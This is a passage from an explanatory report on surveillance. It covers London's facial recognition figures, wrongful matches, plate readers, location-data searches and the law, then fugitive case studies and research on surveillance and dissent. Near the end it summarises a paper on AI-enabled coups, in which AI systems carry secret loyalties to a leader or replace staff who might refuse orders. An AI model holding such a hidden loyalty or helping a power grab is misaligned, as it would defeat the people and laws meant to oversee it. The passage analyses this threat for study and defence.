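| September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | | 1 | 173 |
| All of London, January to April 2026 | About 1.94 million | 1,048 | 8 | 505 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, 30 and 31 August 2026 | About 293,000 | 221 | 1 | 129 |

Statewatch (2026), a civil-liberties group, reports 44 arrests for the first four months of 2026, but the Met's entries for January alone total 112.

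In those four months, officers confirmed eight alerts as false and couldn't confirm another 19, so between 97 and 99 per cent of alerts were right. In the earlier example of a million passers-by, 8 per cent were right. London does better because its threshold is strict and wanted people are more common there than in the example. The watchlists held about 17,000 to 18,000 people, and roughly one passing face in 1,900 raised a correct alert.

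Officers took no action after about 400 of the 1,048 correct alerts. Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who opposes the cameras, reports in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that officers stopped 925 people in 2025 and took no further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. Many of those 925 were probably on the watchlist because of a court order and turned out to be obeying it. At the 2025 Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

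The Met defends live facial recognition largely by citing offenders whom officers might otherwise have missed. One man arrested at that Carnival had been wanted since October 2015 for harassing a woman. In January 2025 the cameras identified a 73-year-old registered sex offender, and officers found him with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. He received two years in prison. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests in the first row were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* adds that the technology saves police time and money.

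These cases are strong evidence that the cameras find people, but not that the cameras are the best use of police time. Garbett objects that the Met have published no full costs and that most arrests are for theft. The Met report that crime fell during the Croydon pilot, but do not compare Croydon with similar areas without cameras.

The evidence on missing people is weaker still. The Met's policy allows special deployments in places where missing people are likely to be, but every deployment listed from January to early September 2026 was for a crime hotspot or an event. Garbett says the Met don't use the system to find missing people.

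London is now moving from vans to fixed cameras. In August 2026, Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition cameras to be installed in Oxford Street* (2026) reported that the mayor wanted permanent cameras on the city's main shopping street, and Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) said they would start in December. "Permanent" may overstate the plan, because the Met said in June that the West End cameras would be static but movable, and police in the Croydon pilot switched the cameras on only when officers were on the street to respond.

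### Missing children and rioters in Delhi

Delhi's police first used face recognition to look for missing people. In a trial in April 2018, they compared photographs of about 45,000 children in care homes with pictures of missing children, and reported nearly 3,000 matches in four days. If those matches were correct, they are a strong argument for face recognition. But later that year the police told the Delhi High Court that the system's accuracy was 2 per cent, and in 2019 a ministry told the court that the system sometimes failed to tell boys from girls. The two accounts probably rely on different measures, and neither included enough detail to show how many children went home because of the software.

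The police later used face recognition to look for suspects in the city's 2020 riots. In 2022 the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, published the police's answers to its information requests. The police said they treated a similarity score of 80 per cent or more as a positive match, and could still investigate people who scored lower if other evidence pointed to them. Algorithms score similarity on different scales, so a score of 80 per cent doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance that the match is right.

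### Wrongful stops and arrests

In February 2024, Metropolitan Police cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him. The officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He later received a settlement.

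The Met say that nobody has been arrested because of a false live alert, which is consistent with Thompson's case. Of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, officers spoke to six, each for under five minutes. Eight of the ten were Black, according to the BBC. The Met call the imbalance statistically insignificant, and ten cases are too few to measure a bias or rule one out.

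The best-known wrongful arrests come from searches after a crime, when police submit a picture and receive a list of similar faces. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software matched a blurred shop video with an old driving-licence photograph, and held him for about 30 hours. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with.

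In both cases a witness had picked the suspect's photograph from a line-up. The software had chosen that photograph because it resembled the culprit, so a witness was likely to make the same mistake, and the identification was not independent confirmation. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that police would no longer make arrests or hold line-ups on the basis of face recognition alone. An officer in London can compare the alert with the person in front of him and ask for identification, whereas a detective with a ranked list may not meet the suspect until the arrest.

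### Number plates and joined databases

Cars are easier to recognise than faces because each carries a number plate designed to identify it. A number-plate reader photographs a passing car, converts the plate into text and stores it with the time and place. It also compares the number with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles and alerts the police to a match. The stored records let police search later for cars that nobody suspected when they passed. Flock Safety, a large US supplier, normally keeps these records for 30 days.

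Police can stop the wrong car even when a license plate is read correctly. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four children at gunpoint after an alert for a stolen vehicle. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana whose plate had the same number as hers.

A town's license plate readers record only the cars that pass through it, but Flock lets police forces share their records, so a single search can cover local systems across the country. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras, some of them in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records released later showed his office had opened a "death investigation". Local governments can withdraw from such networks. Crow's Nest reports that in October 2026 the head of New York's Ulster County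 barred county agencies from deploying Flock cameras.

Investigators can also combine different kinds of databases to fill gaps in each. According to Citizen Lab, police in Texas were looking for a driver suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants but couldn't identify the driver from the number plate. They had a shop receipt from the investigation, so an analyst used Webloc to look for phones that had been at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint, and found six. The sheriff did not say whether this led to an arrest.

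Such searches work because few phones are near several crime scenes at the relevant times. Suppose a city has a million phones and 1 per cent of them are near each of three scenes when the crimes occur. If people move independently, 10,000 phones will be near the first scene, 100 near the first two, and one near all three by chance. In practice more will match, because people who live or work near one scene often pass the others. Tucson police searched this way for phones near a series of thefts and burglaries, and found an address to which the same phones returned after each crime.

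Joining databases also spreads their errors. A wrong name from a face search can lead police to the wrong car, and records of that car's journeys can then lead them to the wrong house. The evidence then looks well supported, even though it all depends on the wrong name.

### What the law limits

*Chatrie v. United States*, the geofence case from Virginia, set the most important recent US limit on location searches. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Carpenter* had already covered days or months of a suspect's phone records, while *Chatrie* concerned a few hours. The vote was six to three. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the argument that people lose their privacy by switching on Google's location history. Police therefore need a valid warrant, but the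 law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the majority did not decide whether the one in this case was valid.

The Court also did not decide how the Fourth Amendment applies when the government buys the data. In the passage that Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes, the police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the information, whereas Webloc's customers buy it. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchased data, and agencies can still make that argument.

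The argument that agencies should need a warrant to buy location data has become stronger. Kagan wrote that using a phone in ordinary ways doesn't make its data something companies can freely pass to the government. If so, it is hard to see why paying for the data should make a difference. Until a court or Congress decides, an agency that would need a warrant to get a phone's movements from Google may be able to buy them from a broker without one. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress asked for an investigation into such purchases.

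The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery.

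A member state must first pass a law that allows such use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each case in advance. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically looking for. A London watchlist of 17,000 people, many of them wanted for theft, would be very hard to fit into these rules. But the ban covers only live searches, and police can search recordings afterwards under looser conditions, so they may still be able to identify a passer-by the next day. In October 2026, French police were going through footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to Crow's Nest.

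Britain has no statute on live face recognition. In April 2026, the judges Holgate and Farbey held that the Metropolitan Police's policy limits officers' discretion enough to count as law. For example, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and treats one as a crime hotspot only if it ranks in the top quarter of its police area for crime or for the rise in crime. The judges did not decide whether the scanning was proportionate, because the claimants hadn't asked them to. The policy doesn't apply to covert use. Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* (2026) reports that the claimants' side plans to appeal.

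Other laws restrict the simplest defence, covering the face. Germany has banned disguises at demonstrations since 1985, and in France since 2019 a protester who hides her face without good reason during a disturbance risks a year in prison. Nassau County, New York, made it a crime in 2024 to wear a mask in public to conceal one's identity, with exemptions for health and religion. In England, police can order people in a designated area to remove face coverings. Even without such an order, covering the face can attract police attention. During a trial of facial recognition in London in 2019, officers stopped a man who had covered his face near the cameras, photographed him and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

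### What only deployment can show

Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the Met's cameras without triggering an alert, so the Met's arrest figures, unlike NIST's tests, are of little use for estimating a fugitive's chance of passing a single camera undetected.

The Metropolitan Police's use of live face recognition shows how a wanted person's chance of meeting a camera builds up. The Met used it 23 times in 2023 and 231 times in 2025, so a wanted Londoner's risk of meeting a camera grew about tenfold in two years, even if the software didn't improve. One man wanted since October 2015 had already been free for over four years when the Met moved from trials to operational use in early 2020, and the force used the cameras only nine times in the next three years. Fixed cameras could raise the risk again without better software.

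Deployment also shows whom a system is used against, which no accuracy test can predict. Tucson's police bought Tangles and Webloc to investigate sex trafficking. According to their own report, they also used the tools to monitor protests during visits by presidential candidates and to find a man suspected of stealing cigarettes worth thousands of dollars.

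## People who tried to disappear

Each case record covers one person, so it can show how a fugitive stayed hidden, for how long, and how the pursuer found them. These records are a poor guide to how often hiding succeeds, because nearly every detailed account ends with an arrest or a death, and people who are still hidden have not revealed their methods.

Suppose 100 people go into hiding. Cameras lead police to 30 of them, tips lead to 20, and nobody finds the other 50. A researcher who studied only the solved cases would credit cameras with 60 per cent of the captures, although they led police to only 30 per cent of the people who hid. This is a form of survivorship bias in which only the people who failed to stay hidden enter the record. Newspapers add to the distortion by favouring long manhunts and notorious suspects.

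### Living under another name

On 15 August 2009 the journalist Evan Ratliff set out to vanish for 30 days while the public hunted him. *Wired* magazine would pay him $3,000 if he lasted the month, and $5,000 to anyone who found him and said the password "fluke", according to KPBS's *Tracking A 'Missing' Man By Virtual Bread Crumbs* (2009). He travelled around the United States, took the name James Donald Gatz and told nobody where he was, according to Heussner's *'Missing' Wired Magazine Writer Tracked Down* (2009). MPR News' *Hiding your online tracks* (2010) reports that a stranger located him by infiltrating his social network and caught him in New Orleans after 25 days.

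The rules required Ratliff to go places and stay active online, so he couldn't spend the month hiding in one place. The contest therefore tested whether a man with a new name could keep up a fairly public life, and it tested only one man. Still, his pursuers found him in less than four weeks with no police powers and only a modest reward as an incentive.

Daniela Klette lived under a false name for far longer. A former member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing German militant group that dissolved in 1998, she spent about 30 years on the run. When police arrested her in a Berlin flat in February 2024, she faced charges over six armed robberies between 1999 and 2016. Police said she had lived in the city as "Claudia Ivone" for some 20 years, according to Counter Extremism Project's *Germany* (2026), and how she managed it remains unclear.

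Journalists had found a lead on her months earlier. According to the conference Nordic Media Days, a podcast team for the German broadcaster ARD began looking for her after a listener's tip and asked Michael Colborne of the investigative group Bellingcat for help. Colborne ran her wanted pictures through face-search tools that anyone can use. They returned photographs of a much older woman called Claudia Ivone, who had taken part in Berlin's Afro-Brazilian scene and practised capoeira, a Brazilian martial art. Newser's *AI Tools Located Long-Sought Militant Suspect in Minutes* reports that this took about 30 minutes.

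The police don't credit the face search with her arrest. The head of the state criminal police in Lower Saxony said a tip from the public in November 2023 led to it, according to JURIST's *German authorities arrest far-left RAF militia fugitive member in Berlin* (2024). Even if that is right, her false name could no longer protect her from a journalist who had half an hour to search, because photos of her in her new life were on Facebook. The search gave Colborne a name, a city and a circle of acquaintances, but someone still had to find out where she lived.

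Matteo Messina Denaro, a Sicilian mafia boss, also hid for 30 years. According to The Local's *Messina Denaro*, he lived in a modest flat a few kilometres from his home town until police arrested him outside a private cancer clinic in Palermo on 16 January 2023.

Police wiretapped the relatives of mafia boss Messina Denaro and learned that he had cancer, BusinessLIVE (2023) reports. A month before his arrest, officers secretly planting recording devices in his sister's home also found a handwritten note inside a chair leg, according to Arab News' *Sister's note led police to mafia boss Messina Denaro*. Investigators looked for patients of a similar age and condition, partly in the national health system's database. One patient, Andrea Bonafede, had undergone surgery in Mazara del Vallo while his mobile phone was active in another part of Sicily. Investigators presumed that the real Bonafede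 was with his phone, so the surgery patient was probably somebody else.

A contradiction between the hospital record and the phone record exposed the borrowed identity, whereas linkage usually identifies people through records that agree. Bonafede's name came with a genuine medical file, but the real Bonafede was alive and left records of his own. The computer search was practical only because police had learned from the family's conversations to look among cancer patients.

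### A protester in the Moscow metro

Nikolay Glukhin made no attempt to hide. On 23 August 2019 he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) sets out what happened next:

- On 24 August, police who were monitoring the internet reported finding a photograph of him. They took screenshots from a public channel on the messaging service Telegram.
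- By 26 August they had his name and home address.
- On 30 August they arrested him at a metro station. Glukhin says they told him that the metro's face-recognition cameras had identified him. The police report mentions only "operational-search activities".

A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure. Such a small penalty suggests that the search took the police very little effort. They also used stored video to retrace his journey. In early September they obtained recordings from 22 cameras at another station and extracted more images of him from the day of the protest. Moscow had over 3,000 cameras with live face recognition in September 2017 and more than 220,000 by 2022.

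In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression, according to its press release, *Use of facial-recognition technology breached rights of Moscow underground protestor* (2023). The judges found no "pressing social need" for using technology as intrusive as facial recognition against a peaceful protester, and warned that its use could discourage others from protesting.

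Cocito (2024) explains in *Glukhin v. Russia* that under the ruling, police may still use the technology if detailed rules provide safeguards against arbitrary use, which matter most for live recognition. Russia's government had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022, so the judgment is more likely to restrain other European governments than the Moscow police.

### Known but not found

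New Zealand's police knew who Tom Phillips was and roughly where he was, but took almost four years to find him. In December 2021 he disappeared from the small rural township of Marokopa with his three children, aged five, seven and eight. The family lived in steep country covered in dense bush for 1,358 days, according to 1News' *Inside the four-year search for Tom Phillips and his children* (2025).

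New Zealand Police's *Police release further detail about search for Phillips family* (2025) lists what the searchers used: specialist armed units, military helicopters, thermal imaging, hidden motion-activated cameras and drones that flew for 111 hours in April 2025. The searchers never found a campsite, because the bush hid the ground from almost every angle and the family kept moving.

Hunters filmed Phillips and the children in October 2024, and hidden cameras recorded them that November and again in April 2025, according to the Independent Police Conduct Authority's *Police shooting of Tom Phillips justified* (2026). In the earlier calculation of a year in hiding, the first detection ended it. Phillips stayed free after several detections because a trail camera picture showed only where he had been, and police say they never had a chance to intervene safely, since he was armed and they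 feared for the children.

At about 2.20 a.m. on 8 September 2025, a member of the public saw Phillips breaking into a warehouse in the town of Piopio and called the police. One officer tracked his quad bike while another laid spikes across its route. Phillips shot and nearly killed the second officer, and a third officer shot Phillips dead. Police recovered the children safely that day.

In Australia, Dezi Freeman stayed hidden for seven months from a much more intense search. He shot dead two police officers at Porepunkah, Victoria, in August 2025 and fled. The search used drones, helicopters and dogs, and at one point involved around 450 police, according to the German broadcaster DW. In February 2026 the police said they "strongly believed" he was dead, which The New Daily (2026) suggests may have been a ploy to draw him out.

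On 30 March police found Freeman in a shipping container near a main road, about 150 kilometres from Porepunkah, and shot him dead after a three-hour standoff. The Nightly's *Dezi Freeman call intercepted days after Porepunkah double police shooting* reports that a car linked to an associate had repeatedly travelled between Porepunkah and the area where he was hiding. Those trips and a tip from the public led police to the property. Countryman, an Australian newspaper, cites unnamed police sources as saying the tip came from a person close to Freeman.

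### What ended each case

| Person | Time | Pursuer | Main protection | What led to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratliff | 25 days | Members of the public | False name | A stranger who infiltrated his social network |
| Klette | About 30 years | German police, later journalists | False name and a new social circle | A public tip, according to police; journalists had traced her by face search |
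| Messina Denaro | 30 years | Italian police | Borrowed identity, accomplices | Relatives' conversations, then health and phone records |
| Glukhin | 7 days | Moscow police | None | Pictures on Telegram, then face recognition |
| Phillips | Almost 4 years | New Zealand police | Dense bush, probably some helpers | A witness to a break-in |
| Freeman | 7 months | Australian police | Remote hideout, alleged helpers | An associate's car trips and a tip |

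Software made the decisive identification only in the case of Glukhin, who had taken no precautions. A tip decided Phillips's case, helped to decide Freeman's and, if the police are right, led to Klette. Relatives unwittingly gave away Messina Denaro. Ratliff made a mistake by letting a stranger into his social network, but Phillips and Messina Denaro were exposed by needs they couldn't put off for ever. Armellini, a Reuters journalist, reports that Paolo Guido, a prosecutor in Palermo, said after Messina Denaro's arrest that illness forces fugitives "to come out into the open".

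Six well-known cases are too few to show how common each kind of clue is, but the FBI's Ten Most Wanted list offers a larger sample. Between 1950 and March 2026 it included 540 fugitives, of whom the authorities captured or located 501, according to the Wikipedia article *FBI Ten Most Wanted Fugitives*. Help from the public led to 163 of those, or about a third. That share is probably higher than for ordinary fugitives, since the list exists to attract tips. The other two-thirds are cases that ended in any other way, from wiretaps to surrender. Most of the list's history also predates face search and large location databases.

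The latest figures contain a slight hint of change. By March 2025, the authorities had found 496 people, 163 of them through public tips, according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *FBI Marks 75th Year Of 'Ten Most Wanted Fugitives' List*. None of the five they found over the next year was credited to public tips, but five cases are far too few to show that machines are replacing informants.

### Helpers, supplies and a former life

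In remote bush, Phillips could avoid street cameras, thermal imaging and drones, but he still needed food, fuel and money. The police searched for a supply route as well as a campsite. They believed he was behind a series of burglaries and vehicle thefts in 2023, and in May of that year he used firearms to rob a bank. The robbery led to a warrant for his arrest, which gave the police more reason to pursue him. Each trip into town also carried a risk of meeting a witness, and those risks added up over the years.

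A helper can make such trips on a fugitive's behalf. Police believe that a small group helped Phillips at various stages, but they closed their investigation into his supporters without charging anyone, for lack of evidence (New Zealand Police, 2026). In Freeman's case, police arrested eight people in three states on 1 December 2026 and allege that they were "instrumental" in helping him (The Queenslander, *Cross-border Freeman investigation leads arrests*, 2026), but no court has yet tested that allegation.

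Helpers also give the police more people to watch. Freeman could stay inside a container, but his associate's car had to use the roads. Messina Denaro had a network of accomplices, and ANSA's *A couple who allegedly helped Mafia* (2023) reports that police detained a couple on suspicion of protecting him two months after his arrest. Such a network can keep a man hidden near his home for decades if its members stay loyal, but even loyal relatives talk to each other, and police can overhear them.

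A fugitive can hide without living in the wilderness. In October 2026 the US Marshals Service announced the arrest of a man wanted for a 2012 kidnapping in Iowa. He had lived in California under an alias for nearly 14 years and worked as a chef, according to FOX6 News Milwaukee's *Fugitive wanted in violent kidnapping found after 14 years living double life* (2026). Like Klette, he had started a new life among other people. Such a life gives a fugitive an income and company, but also colleagues and neighbours who may see a wanted notice.

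Phillips gave up much more and made his children do the same. They lived for almost four years without school or health care, in conditions that a government minister called squalid.

### How hard anyone looked

Some fugitives may also stay hidden for a long time because the search is weak. The FBI is actively looking for about 12,000 fugitives at any given time, according to the article *FBI Ten Most Wanted Fugitives, 2020s*, and fewer than one in a thousand of them can be on a list of ten. The list's 93 per cent success rate comes from cases that received exceptional publicity and effort, so it doesn't give the odds for other fugitives.

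A count of unresolved warrants also wouldn't show how many people are good at hiding, because it would combine fugitives like Freeman with people no officer has looked for since they moved house, such as the father in the earlier example who owes child support. To separate the two groups, a researcher would need to know how much work went into each case, and few agencies publish that.

The public inquiry into the Phillips case provides a rare account of that work. *Tom Phillips inquiry finds agencies could have brought the children home sooner* (News Wire, 2026) reports that when the children disappeared for the second time, police took a low-key approach instead of launching the kind of search they had launched three months earlier. They based this decision on what the inquiry called a "misconceived view" that the children's welfare was not a concern. The inquiry also found that police didn't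 seek surveillance warrants or bring in the military early enough (Graham-McLay, *Inquiry into New Zealand man who hid his kids in forest*, 2026).

The clearest missed chance came on 28 May 2023. A woman rang the police to say that a man had asked her for help starting his car, that she had seen children with it, and that her mother-in-law thought he was Phillips. She had photographed him at her door. Police sent a unit but diverted it to another call, then closed the job 90 minutes after she rang without visiting her house or the road where the car had stood. Searchers later found the car near two of the family's camps, so a prompt visit might have led police to the campsite they spent two more years looking for.

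Police accept that they were slow, but Deputy Commissioner Jill Rogers says Phillips was so determined that acting sooner would not have changed the outcome. Nobody can settle that now, but he stayed hidden for at least part of those four years because of police decisions rather than the limits of their drones and cameras.

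## Dissent and the concentration of power

New Zealand's police were looking for one man in the bush, but a government that fears a revolt may only need to find the few people who would start one, or convince everyone else that it could. It is hard to measure whether surveillance reduces dissent, because governments buy most of it for places where they already expect trouble. A simple comparison of cities might therefore find the most cameras in the most restless places even if the cameras reduced dissent.

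### Face recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gets around this problem by matching 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police agencies' purchases of face-recognition software. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

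The researchers then used the weather, which officials can't control, to test whether face recognition suppresses unrest. Certain combinations of thunder, rain and visibility made local unrest more likely, mostly on days when people were already protesting elsewhere in China. The same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more face-recognition software. An extra standard deviation of past software purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise bring four extra protests would bring three. A similar increase in software and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by about half, but cameras alone made no difference.

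The main estimate is compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Unlike the weather, the software purchases weren't random, so a prefecture that bought the software may also have become stricter in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, and allowing for police hiring hardly changed the result. These checks can't rule out unrecorded changes, such as a new network of informers.

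The counts of unrest also come from news reports, so better censorship could lower the counts even if the number of protests stayed the same. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors consider sensitive to different degrees.

Beraja and colleagues don't argue that China owes its stability mainly to AI. They also found that the purchases helped the industry. Two years after a company's first police contract in an area of unrest, it had produced about 49 per cent more software than it otherwise would have, and such companies became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI because it fears protest can therefore help companies to supply other governments.

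### Arrests, public services and self-censorship

China's older Golden Shield Project offers evidence of what officials do with better information. The central government began to fund it in 2001, and it gave police population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later street cameras. Because counties completed it at different times, Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, could compare changes in counties that had completed it with changes over the same period in counties that hadn't. Where the system was in place, spending on public security and the number of political prisoners rose, while spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods fell.

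Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell determined opponents from mild critics has to keep everyone fairly content. Welfare won't win over the determined opponents, but it can stop the mild critics from joining them. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on welfare for everyone else, so if Xu is right, surveillance also harms people who never protest.

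The ministry chose where to start, though, and may have picked places where it expected trouble. More political prisoners could also reflect more dissent rather than better detection. Xu's findings held after comparing similar counties and adjusting for earlier trends, but these methods can only account for differences that appear in the data. The findings also seem at odds with Beraja and colleagues' result that police hired fewer people after buying AI. Both can be true if the money was spent on equipment, but digital repression isn't necessarily cheap.

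Both studies measure what governments did or what crowds did in public, but surveillance might also stop people from reading about sensitive topics. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency could monitor. Penney's *Chilling Effects* found a sudden, statistically significant drop in visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics after the news. The articles covered 48 topics that the US government said it tracked on social media, such as "Al Qaeda" and "extremism", according to The Next Web (2016).

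Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary of the research, puts the drop at nearly 30 per cent, while The Intercept (2016) puts it at 20 per cent. Monthly views rose from 2.2 million to 3 million over the 16 months before the leaks and then fell below 2 million, so the size of the drop depends a lot on which earlier months are used for comparison.

The cause is also uncertain. Strategic Study India (2016), a blog, suggests that the enormous news story about surveillance may have distracted readers. But Penney found that traffic fell further for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive, which distraction alone wouldn't obviously explain. Still, reading about terrorism isn't dissent, and the study can't show whether anyone stayed away from a protest.

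### How one arrest can stop a protest

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a small change in a crowd can decide whether a protest happens. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before she joins. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins her, then the person with threshold 2 joins them, and eventually all 100 are protesting.

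If the person with threshold 1 is removed, the first protester still starts, but the next most willing person is waiting for two others, so nobody joins. The protest shrinks from 100 people to one, even though the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 50 and a pollster would find the two crowds equally unhappy.

N(*x*) is the number of people with a threshold of *x* or less. If *x* people act now, N(*x*) people will act at the next step. The protest stops growing when N(*x*) = *x*. The table applies this rule to some other changes.

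| What happens | People who act |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Police arrest the person with threshold 1 | 1 |
| Police arrest someone at random | 49.5 on average |
| Police arrest the person with threshold 1, and anger lowers everyone else's threshold by one (but not below zero) | 99 |
| Police arrest nobody, but fear of being watched raises every threshold by one | 0 |

The difference between the second and third rows is the value of surveillance to the police, who can use it to decide whom to arrest. In the last row, surveillance has an effect even when the police never use what they collect. But in the fourth row, only a little anger is enough to reverse the result. The model can't predict whether an arrest will end a protest or make it grow unless we know how people will react to the arrest.

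Real crowds are also less fragile than Granovetter's example. Suppose there are 200 people, two for each threshold. Arresting both people with threshold 1 no longer stops the rest, because the two who start are enough to bring in the two with threshold 2. Police would have to arrest several of the right people at once. In a real city, people respond more to their friends than to the total number acting, which they may not know.

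The anger seems to depend on what the police do and who sees it. Xu cites research on Guatemala by the political scientist Christopher Sullivan, which found that repressing secret organising could destroy opposition groups, while repressing open protest led to more dissent. Surveillance makes it easier to repress secret organising, so it may reduce the anger as well as the protest. Awareness of surveillance can have the opposite effect. In survey experiments in China with over 2,000 respondents, published in 2025, people who learned that the state used monitoring for repression supported the monitoring less, especially when it involved their phones. But people who express less support in a survey may not be willing to protest.

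Phones also help protesters find each other. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which the spread of social media supported protest movements. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) uses game theory to model a government that tries to stop opponents before they mobilise, with technology that can help either side. The model suggests that new technology may strengthen authoritarian control on balance. This result depends on assumptions about how governments and opponents behave, so it is weaker evidence than another empirical study would be.

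### The staff of a secret police

Finding the right person to arrest used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 180,000 unofficial informers in a country of 16.4 million. Even with one employee or informer for every 60 people, the Stasi couldn't listen to everybody.

Suppose each East German spoke 16,000 words a day, a typical figure for adults. A person reading transcripts at 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 2.2 million people, more than one in eight East Germans. A language model would have to process about 350 billion tokens (word fragments), which would cost $35,000 a day at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens.

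This leaves out the cost of recording and transcribing the speech, and of checking the many people wrongly flagged when a whole population is searched. But a few thousand officers might do what millions of readers couldn't, and trying to identify one person already costs only a few dollars.

A large staff was expensive, but it also limited the ruler's power, because its members could refuse orders, warn people or talk to journalists. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. Snowden was also an insider, and the change in Wikipedia readers' behavior was a reaction to his leaks. Replacing 1,000 analysts with software removes people who might have objected. This is the strongest reason to think that AI changes the nature of repression as well as making it cheaper.

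Informers also caused social harm. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the government's legitimacy. A ruler who replaces informers with software may therefore preserve much of the fear while causing less resentment.

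No large state has yet handed surveillance over to machines entirely. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe how China has combined digital technology with grassroots organisations. People who know a neighbourhood can notice things that cameras miss, and someone still has to go to people's homes to question or detain them.

### Taking power and keeping it

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that crowds weren't the main danger to totalitarian governments. War destroyed Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because later leaders lost faith in the system, partly after comparing it with richer and freer countries abroad. Surveillance that helped a ruler detect doubters among possible successors could prevent such a change. So could a world government, since its leaders would have no freer country to compare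 it with.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one remains. He admits these are guesses, but the gap between them shows that surveillance matters less to his argument than whether any country remains outside the system.

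Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the same need for staff. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many coups have failed because they didn't. AI systems that could do those jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary. The paper describes three ways in which this could become dangerous:

- A head of state or company replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to that leader and not to the law.
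- Someone who helps to build the systems gives them a secret loyalty, which survives when the army or the government adopts them.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at weapons development, strategy or hacking.

Surveillance would help in each case, because the plotters could identify the officers and politicians likely to resist before those people knew about one another. In Granovetter's terms, the plotters could remove everyone with a low threshold for joining the resistance at the same time.

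The paper recommends that AI developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. Much of the danger depends on how far AI can replace soldiers as well as analysts. It also depends on timing, since a government, its parliament and its rivals could watch one another if they had similar systems. The argument is most convincing for a period when one group is well ahead.

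### What data doesn't give a ruler

The Stasi's files give good reason to doubt that information is enough to prevent an uprising. In June 1989 the Stasi reported that the country had about 160 opposition groups with 2,500 active members, and it considered about 60 of those members the hard core. It had identified the people with low thresholds five months before the Berlin Wall opened. But everyone else's threshold fell as the Soviet Union made clear that it would not intervene, Hungary opened its border and thousands left, and a list of 60 names was of little use once tens of thousands of people were willing to march.

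Better software might have detected the change in mood sooner, but the leaders would still have had to believe the warning and choose a sensible response. Officials who fear a ruler also have reasons to hide bad news or report disloyalty that doesn't exist. Automated analysis could bypass some of these officials, but it could equally give a suspicious ruler a longer list of innocent people to arrest.

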